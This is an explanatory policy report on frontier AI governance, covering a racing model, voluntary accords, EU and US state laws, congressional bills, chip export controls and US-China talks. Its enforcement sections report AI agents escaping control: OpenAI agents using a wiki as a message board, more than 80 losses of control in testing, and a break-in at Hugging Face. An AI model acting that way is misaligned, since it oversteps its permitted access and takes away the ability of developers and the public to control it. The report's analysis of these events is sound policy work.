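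The total hurdle, *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, is 8.25 percent. Here *N* is the number of developers (3), *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5), and *κ* measures how much an early arrival helps (0.075). At that value of *κ*, a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

If a single rule set the research share for all three, none of them could gain or lose a place in the race, and the rule would account for everyone's losses. Only the first 0.25 percent would remain. The table shows the size of the effect.

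| Situation | Share of computing power for capabilities research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 75% |
| They race, but each gives 25% to safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
| They race, but safety research is a quarter more productive | 61% | 66% |
| One developer cuts its share to 0.06% | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Arriving early no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
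| One rule for all, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| One rule for all, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

Development continues even in the last row. This slow path takes 69 months, compared with 18 for the racers. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so it grows almost 2,900 times over those 69 months. By the end, 0.06 percent of a developer's computing power would be more than everything it had at the start.

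### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then assumed that racing developers devote half of their computing power to capabilities research. The strength of the contest, *κ*, is the value at which the model reproduces that half, so it isn't a measurement of how strongly AI companies want to win. The model shows that if they race this fast despite this much danger, discounting and indifference to others' losses cannot fully explain why.

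The contest's share of the blame also depends on which pressure is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between the race and the common rule. Removing it after the harm to others closes only 39 percent, because each pressure multiplies the other. The average is 65 percent. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race to 25 percent, the average falls to 44 percent, and harm to others becomes slightly more important than the contest.

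If the danger of a race at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of *κ* can reproduce the assumed speed. This poses a problem because surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. The surveys do not directly contradict the model, since they did not ask about a race at full speed, which should be more dangerous. But someone who thinks the danger is small has little reason to rely on the model's figures.

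The common rule in the model also maximises only the developers' joint profit. It leaves out the years customers would wait for better products, which would favour more speed if counted, and the public's losses in a catastrophe, which would favour less.

### What auditors can and cannot change

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, since it sets no limit on speed and each developer gains as much as before from going faster. In the model, audits can reduce the danger only by improving safety work, and developers then undo part of the improvement. Making safety research a quarter more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if nobody changed speed. But waiting would then add less safety, so the developers speed up and the chance falls only to 66 percent.

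Even so, the table supports audits more than Gan's conclusion suggests. If every developer gave a quarter of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall by 21 percentage points, more than if one developer almost stopped. But the accord doesn't require companies to spend anything extra on safety, let alone five times as much. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work without asking whether it should have more.

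Auditors cannot make a company more willing to wait for profits. They could weaken the contest if a bad report delayed a model or drove away customers, but the accord gives them no power to delay models and does not require companies to publish the results. Audits also don't make developers bear the harm they cause to others, which would take something like legal liability.

Part of Gan's result follows from the assumption that each developer fixes its research share once and cannot respond to the others, which rules out a truce in the model whatever the auditors discover. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms do respond, and evaluators who reveal hidden progress can sustain a truce. The accord's auditors are unlikely to do this, because they check safety controls rather than speed and report to the company's own board rather than to its rivals. The companies could change this without a new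 law, for example by letting the auditors confirm to the other signatories that a company had delayed as promised.

Gan finds that the race could also be slowed if every developer published its capabilities research immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Gan concedes that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that publishing would also inform foreign rivals. The model also covers only the danger of AI escaping human control, and leaves out people who might use the published research to do harm.

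### The Dumfries House Principles

Talks in Britain that autumn produced a much looser document. In September King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts private discussions, then ran confidential talks. It published ten Dumfries House Principles at a Buckingham Palace reception on 4 December. The participants included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and from Amazon and Microsoft, the two companies absent from the White House accord.

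Nobody seems to have signed anything. LaCasse refers to signatories, but *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) names only participants, and *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the text has no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. The Ditchley Foundation's stated aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

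Most of the principles are too general to check. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) includes the principle that prudence at the frontier is common sense, which a company could affirm even while speeding up its AI development. One principle is more specific and, according to Faisal's summary, requires a human to make any decision to kill or convict somebody, or to deny a person care or freedom. An outsider could check a company's military and hospital contracts against that principle if the company published them, but nobody is assigned to do so.

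The talks may still have been worth holding. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that the text acknowledges "potential existential risks", so competitors now have a common statement of the danger to refer to. The king described "robust debate", some disagreement and a willingness to listen. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes to negotiate a global agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20, and people who have already talked in private may find that easier. But a developer deciding whether to delay its next model can't tell from the principles whether its rivals will delay theirs, though it can at least learn from the White House accord when to expect their auditors.

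### A quick promise or a slower law

The accord's clearest advantage is speed. Its first deadlines fall about three months after the signing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of three serious bills before Congress, but most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The companies can also revise a voluntary standard at their next meeting, which is useful when nobody is sure what to measure. Anthropic found in early 2026 that it could not tell whether its models had crossed its own thresholds, and a law might have fixed those thresholds in place. But the flexibility of voluntary commitments also allowed Anthropic to withdraw its promise to pause.

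In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The accord could become a draft for legislation, since by the time Congress acted, companies would know what an outside auditor needs and what an audit costs. But if Congress simply turned the four layers into law, it would make the audits compulsory and still leave each company free to develop AI as fast as it liked.

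Critics of voluntary agreements worry that binding law will never follow. The Federation of American Scientists' essay *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, which predates the accord, accepts soft law (rules without legal force) as a temporary measure. It warns that treating soft law as permanent leads to "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". Evidence from the chemical industry gives this worry some support, because safety inspectors visited members of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary safety program, less often than other companies.

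It is harder to tell whether the accord has delayed legislation. Trump had resisted new safety rules before the signing, and an agreement with the companies gives him another reason to call such rules unnecessary. Opponents blocked a federal AI bill on the day of the signing, but they might have done so without the accord. Two months later Congress had stronger bills before it than ever, so the accord has not stopped legislators from trying to pass new rules.

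The task force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' last deadline. Its members will know by then whether each company has hired an auditor, but probably not what the auditors found.

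## Binding law on frontier AI in Europe and the United States

Unlike the White House Accord, three laws set penalties for frontier developers that fail to meet their duties. The European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against these developers since August 2026. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

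| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Training that used more than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations; the main duties also require yearly revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California's |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce severe risks, prevent theft, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report critical incidents | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
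| Enforcer | The Commission, through its AI Office | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new oversight office |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to withdraw a model | Yes, from the European market | No | No |

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the European threshold covers models about as large as the best of 2023. The American laws start at about five times GPT-4's total.

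### What the Commission can do

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now demand documents and access to a model for testing, and order a developer to reduce a risk (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

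Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), adds that the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer or for refusing access. Before it orders a company to act, the Commission usually holds talks in which the company can offer voluntary commitments. The Commission can then declare these legally binding.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) gives the date as 1 September.) More than 30 companies received one, and most had not been talking to the office informally. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one.

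In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Act requires such reports "without undue delay", but the Commission would not say when it received this one. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known of the incident for weeks before confirming it publicly. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 11 September a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases". These early steps did not include a fine or an order to withdraw a model.

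### A voluntary code over compulsory duties

The Act states companies' duties in general terms, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice that spells them out. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 40 measures in the code, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

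The Commission promised signatories of the EU code of practice less paperwork and more legal certainty, Andrews reported for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) also expected them to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

Euronews (2025) counted 26 early signatories to the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic is also on the European Commission's list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticized the rest as "overreach". Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). No Chinese company was on the list when TechInformed reviewed it.

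In the model of voluntary safety agreements by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, a developer that refuses to sign may take risks without punishment. Meta can't do this by refusing to sign the code, because the Act binds it anyway. The code therefore has less of a free-riding problem than the chemical industry's Responsible Care did. But if the AI Office goes easier on signatories before it has checked what they do, companies could get leniency by signing without becoming safer, as members of Responsible Care seem to have done.

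### Two American disclosure laws

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from one incident. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The law protects employees who report dangers and forbids false statements about catastrophic risk.

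Under SB 53, the frameworks that companies adopted voluntarily from 2023 have become partly compulsory in California. But each company still writes its own framework, and can loosen it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change. It can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

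The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than California's law. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat offence. After industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines by 90% and brought the bill close to California's law.

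### Do these laws limit speed?

Neither American law limits how fast a company may develop AI. A developer that publishes its framework, follows it and reports its incidents can train its next model as soon as it has the chips.

The European rules come closer to a limit. Under the code's safety chapter, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the model's severe risks acceptable. The company sets its own criteria, as it does under the Seoul commitments, but the code also requires it to send its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, which can question its judgement and punish a breach of the underlying duties. The Act applies to companies that put models on the European market, so it may not cover a developer that trains a model in America and uses it only internally, and internal use is where AI speeds up the development of more AI.

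The fines may also be too small to deter a company in a close race. Suppose a developer has yearly revenue of $50 billion, about the annual rate that The Wall Street Journal reported for OpenAI in late November 2026. The largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days of sales. If the developer broke the rules to release a model three months early, and this raised its sales in those months by a fifth, it would gain $2.5 billion in revenue.

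A 12 percent rise in sales during a three-month lead would match the fine. If the company keeps only half of its extra sales as profit, it needs a 24 percent rise. If it also expects the Commission to catch only half of all offenders, the required rise falls back to 12 percent. A longer lead would be worth more. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about ten minutes of the company's sales.

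Exclusion from a market would be a heavier penalty. If a fifth of the developer's sales were in Europe, losing those sales for a year would cost it up to $10 billion. The Commission's strongest deterrent is therefore its power to withdraw a model, provided that companies believe the Commission would cut European businesses off from a tool they rely on.

### California sues after the event

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

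OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The complaint opens by citing the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the main claim because its definition of a critical incident covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

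Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If each incident were one violation, the penalty would be around $400,000. If the court instead counted one violation for each user whom OpenAI had misled about its safety, and there were a million such users, the maximum would be $5 billion, more than three times the European fine in the example above.

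The suit gives voluntary promises some legal force, since the state's claim of deception relies on what OpenAI had told the public about its safeguards. Companies could respond by keeping their promises or by making fewer of them. The suit could also discourage openness, since AI companies have no protection like the FAA's immunity for pilots who report their mistakes. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, and the state now cites the full number against it. But Bonta's office had reason to act, since it says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages.

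A lawsuit can also come too late. This one followed an attack that did little damage, but after a catastrophe the developer might be unable to pay for the harm.

### Deadlock in Congress

On the day of the White House Accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create a safety board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards and see each frontier model at least 45 days before release. Developers would have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security were in imminent danger. Mills reports fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting 90 days could therefore cost up to $22.5 million, about four hours of sales for the developer in the earlier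 example.

Warner used a procedure that a single senator can block, as Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected. The failure doesn't show that a majority opposed the bill. Cruz said it gave the board and the department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and he spoke of a race with China. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz was negotiating a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but that the talks had stalled.

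The two leading developers were by then asking for binding rules. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that AI that speeds up AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (The News International, *OpenAI calls for binding national AI safety framework*, 2026). OpenAI also backed four safety bills in California. Anthropic had published a framework for legislation in June. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and The Next Web reported that safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. In November, Amodei set out his five principles.

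The table compares these proposals. The second row is based on Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, and the last row is based on Parekh.

| Proposal | Main requirements | Would it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Warner's bill, September | Access for a safety board before release, safety plans, incident reports | Only through 45 days' notice of a release |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | A legal duty of care | Only if the government blocked an unsafe model |
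| OpenAI's call, September | Compulsory tests, outside audits, better security, incident reports | Not directly |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Outside evaluators, who would need no license | Only if the government showed a court an imminent risk of catastrophe |
| Amodei's principles, November | Risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators | Yes, through a waiting period and capability thresholds |

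Amodei's last two principles would require a company to wait before using a much more capable model to build the next one, and would let the government stop the training or use of a model whose capabilities had advanced faster than its safety. None of the laws in force does either. His rules would apply to internal models as well as released ones, so they would cover the stage that the AI Act may miss. The proposal is still an outline and has not been drafted as a bill.

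Congress has also failed to agree on whether a federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Senate negotiators' draft of September 2026 would override state laws.

Developers reasonably prefer one set of rules to fifty, but a weak federal law that replaced stronger state laws would reduce their duties. In June Anthropic wanted Congress to override state law only with a federal system at least as strict, according to The Decoder. Its October draft included wording that would have overridden some state laws. The company then called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. By November Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Americans for Responsible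 Innovation, an advocacy group, wants states to keep their full powers until a strong federal law is in effect.

### Objections to binding rules

AI changes faster than legislation. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) compares lawmakers to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to say hello. Europe's record supports the comparison. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. A legislature can reduce the problem by putting only the basic duty in the law and leaving the details to a code or a regulator. For example, the Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold without a new law. But the code of practice, which was meant to be the flexible part, still came out two months late.

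Regulators may also know too little to write good rules. Amodei accepts that this was true in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the dangers would take. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws first, so that the evidence disclosed could guide stricter laws. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for regulators to require tests and block dangerous models, as the FAA does with aircraft.

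Europe's regulator is still understaffed. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), while the Associated Press counted 38 in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 by 2030. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog (Yicai, 2026).

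A compulsory test can be meaningless if the agency running it has too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposal under which an American agency would test each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if the agency missed a deadline. Such a rule restrains developers only to the extent that the agency can test their models on time. Some useful rules require less expertise. A regulator can check that a company waited 60 days more easily than it can judge whether a model is safe, but it must still decide which models are capable enough for the wait to apply.

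Companies may shape the rules to suit themselves, and New York's amendments and Anthropic's October draft give some support to this objection. Karpf distrusts self-regulation but still sees a role for government. He argues that regulation changes what companies find profitable, and that a race among unrestrained companies is likely to end badly. The remedy for capture is to make the law harder for companies to influence. Anthropic's June framework, for instance, would have evaluators rated and assigned to companies, so that a developer couldn't choose a lenient one. This addresses part of the concern about Boeing's delegated employees. A company's support for a rule is also more convincing when the rule would restrict that company, as a power to stop training would restrict Anthropic.

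Compliance costs are a greater burden for small firms, because a safety report costs about the same to write whatever the company's size. The American laws mostly avoid this problem by exempting developers with revenue below $500 million from their main duties. For a company just above that threshold, compliance costs of $1 million a year would be 0.2 percent of revenue. Few small firms can afford a training run of 10^26 operations anyway, since it costs tens of millions of dollars or more. However, the exemption could allow a company with little revenue but large investments to build a dangerous model without being subject to those duties. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product.

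The last objection is leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places that the restriction doesn't reach. A law that covers every company selling in a market causes less leakage than one that covers only companies working there, because a developer that moves abroad must still obey it to sell in that market. The AI Act applies to Meta, for example, even though Meta is American and refused to sign the code. A company can keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with one of its models in 2024, but the largest American developers have signed the code and still sell there.

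A limit on training would be easier to evade, since a company could train in one country and sell in another. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may still be good to start at home, before an international agreement exists. The United States could do so at less risk than most countries because so many of the leading developers are American. But if a law slowed all of them equally, they would still fear being overtaken by China, though no longer by one another. A long delay could erase the short American lead unless China also slowed down or trade measures held it back.

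## The United States and China: chip controls, talks and treaties

The American government has tried to deal with competition from China by restricting the chips that Chinese companies can use while also talking to the Chinese government.

### Buying time by withholding chips

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them using Dutch machines. The United States and its allies can therefore restrict supply. American export controls are the clearest example of a competitive intervention in AI.

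The safety argument for the controls is that with fewer chips, Chinese developers train smaller models, run fewer experiments and fall further behind. American developers can then give up some of their lead to work on safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the second part of this argument. When capabilities are public and enmity is at its highest, a leader whose lead grows from 0.1 to 0.3 accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster instead of 90 percent.

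The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) justifies the latest controls on national security grounds and doesn't mention gaining time for safety work. The controls have also changed direction several times.

| Date | What the United States did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required a licence to sell China the fastest AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which exchange data with other chips more slowly |
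| October 2023 | Extended the controls to those chips | Nvidia designed the H20, which is much weaker at training |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | A new administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule |
| April to August 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20, then allowed them for 15 percent of the revenue | Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it |
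| December 2025 | Agreed to allow sales of the H200 for 25 percent of the revenue | Chinese companies ordered few |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Existing data centres have until February 2027 to get a licence |

The H200 is about as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so in 2026 China could legally buy a better chip than the ones it lost access to in 2022. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed the "paucity of orders" to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind.

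The rule of November 2026 closes a gap in earlier rules, which controlled where a chip went but not who used it over the internet. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, these chips would need a year to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in Europe's AI Act, and more than ten years to perform 10^26.

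Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power for small models, but not for a frontier model. They cannot easily avoid the limit by splitting their rental across many data centres, because data centres that operate together count as one. But a seller violates the limit only if it knows who the customer is, which gives Chinese companies a reason to rent through intermediaries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

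### A gap of several months

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Amodei's estimate in November was similar.

Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, because American companies had more money and an earlier start. The first rules were also easy to work around. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of late 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. However, DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which is good evidence that the controls held back at least one strong competitor.

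Smuggling has weakened the controls. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If all 140,000 had been H100s working together at 40 percent of their top speed, they could have performed 10^26 operations in about three weeks. In practice, smugglers sell to many buyers, who would find it hard to combine their chips.

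Chinese developers can also get some of the benefits of American computing power through distillation, which chip controls do not prevent. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

Rented chips may have been the most important workaround. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres. If the same is true of other developers, the new rule could widen the gap more than the earlier ones did, though companies that oppose a rule have reason to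 exaggerate its effects.

### Who spends the lead

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when it had a comfortable lead, and spent more than six months testing and improving the model before releasing it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing OpenAI's newer models for safety had only days to do it. By then OpenAI had lost most of its lead, and its closest competitors were American. A lead over China does little to give a company more time for testing when it could lose its customers to another American company.

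The country's lead therefore gives its companies time for safety only if they slow down together or one of them accepts a loss. Anthropic accepted a loss in November 2026 when it delayed pretraining by six weeks, which would use about a fifth of a seven-month lead. This is the best example so far of a developer using its lead for safety, but even with the delay, Anthropic was probably advancing faster than it had been a year earlier.

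The US government may not want companies to use their lead over China to slow down and take more care. Bessent called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. If the lead is a defence, any delay weakens it, and even a larger lead gives the government no reason to ask companies to be more cautious.

### Do the controls make agreement harder?

The main objection to chip controls is that they turn a competitor into an enemy. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators agree that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, each new rule temporarily extends the United States' lead but reduces its later influence over China.

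The controls can also make restraint less attractive to China. In the assurance game with a fine of 1.5, a country gets 3 if both sides hold back and 2.5 if it races alone. If a shortage of chips cuts the value of racing alone to 2, China has more reason to hold back. But if an agreement would also keep China in second place, and China counts that as a loss of 1.2, it gets only 1.8 by holding back and does better to race. Controls help if they reduce China's gain from racing more than they reduce its gain from a truce.

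Each side suspects the other's motives for wanting restraint. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September President Trump dismissed fears of AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States.

China agreed to talks in May 2026 and again in September, four years after the first controls. On 19 November, the day the rule on foreign data centres took effect, Xi Jinping asked Trump for closer coordination on AI safety. These events do not support the strongest version of the objection, that China will refuse to talk while the controls remain. But China gave up almost nothing by talking. An agreement to slow down would be a harder test, because China would be giving up its chance to catch up.

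The controls could help with that test if the United States offered to relax them in return for restraint it could verify. At present they apply however carefully Chinese developers behave, so they don't reward caution. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the two countries' trade negotiators now coordinate most of the talks on AI, and the talks are likely to cover export controls. That would make such a bargain possible, but the United States could also relax the controls in return for something unrelated to safety, as it did when it allowed sales of the H200 for a share of the revenue.

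### What the two presidents agreed

Trump and Xi first discussed the subject in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports only that they agreed to hold talks between the two governments. The Council on Foreign Relations compared the two sides' accounts of the summit. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* found "a mutually useful ambiguity" in them, with the White House presenting a package of deals and Beijing presenting a doctrine.

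Economic officials met in New York before Xi's visit to Washington in September. They discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two governments published a more modest plan to hold a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

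On 19 November the presidents met again in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent announced on American television that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention a military agreement. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

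| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September, in writing) | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet next by November | An "AI Dialogue", to meet next in November |
| Incident channel (September, in writing) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control (November) | Bessent: no major military operation without a human being involved | Xi: AI should always remain under human control |
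| Common rules (November) | Trump: global regulation could hold back innovation | Xi: the two countries should coordinate against safety risks |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it. If the two governments' accounts differ even on a name, they could easily disagree about what counts as an incident. Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

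A channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, China might mistake the break-in for a government attack unless somebody quickly explained what had happened. But a channel only works if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before an emergency.

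Bessent's promise about military AI is vague. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then only of "major" operations, and Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the promise would work. The promise also would not slow the development of more capable AI. The two presidents disagreed publicly on that question, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

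No written agreement between the United States and China limits either country's AI. They have agreed to consult each other, but neither would face a penalty if it stopped.

### A treaty that made staying out expensive

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how a treaty can do more. It required countries to cut their production and use of CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. A country that stayed out would have shared the benefit and avoided the cost, and its factories could have sold CFCs to everyone else.

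The treaty dealt with this free-riding by restricting trade. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them and buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Scott Barrett, whose climate experiments tested how groups respond to a danger line, argued in a 2003 book that these restrictions were central to the treaty's success.

Suppose a country saves 3 by staying out but loses 0.5 in trade with each member. With four members, it loses 2 and stays out. With eight, it loses 4 and joins, which makes staying out more costly for the next country. The turning point is six members. If the members also pay the country 1 to join, the turning point falls to four.

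The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals, and richer members paid into a fund, set up in 1990, to cover the added costs. They promised $160 million for the first three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and the world has since phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals that the treaty controls.

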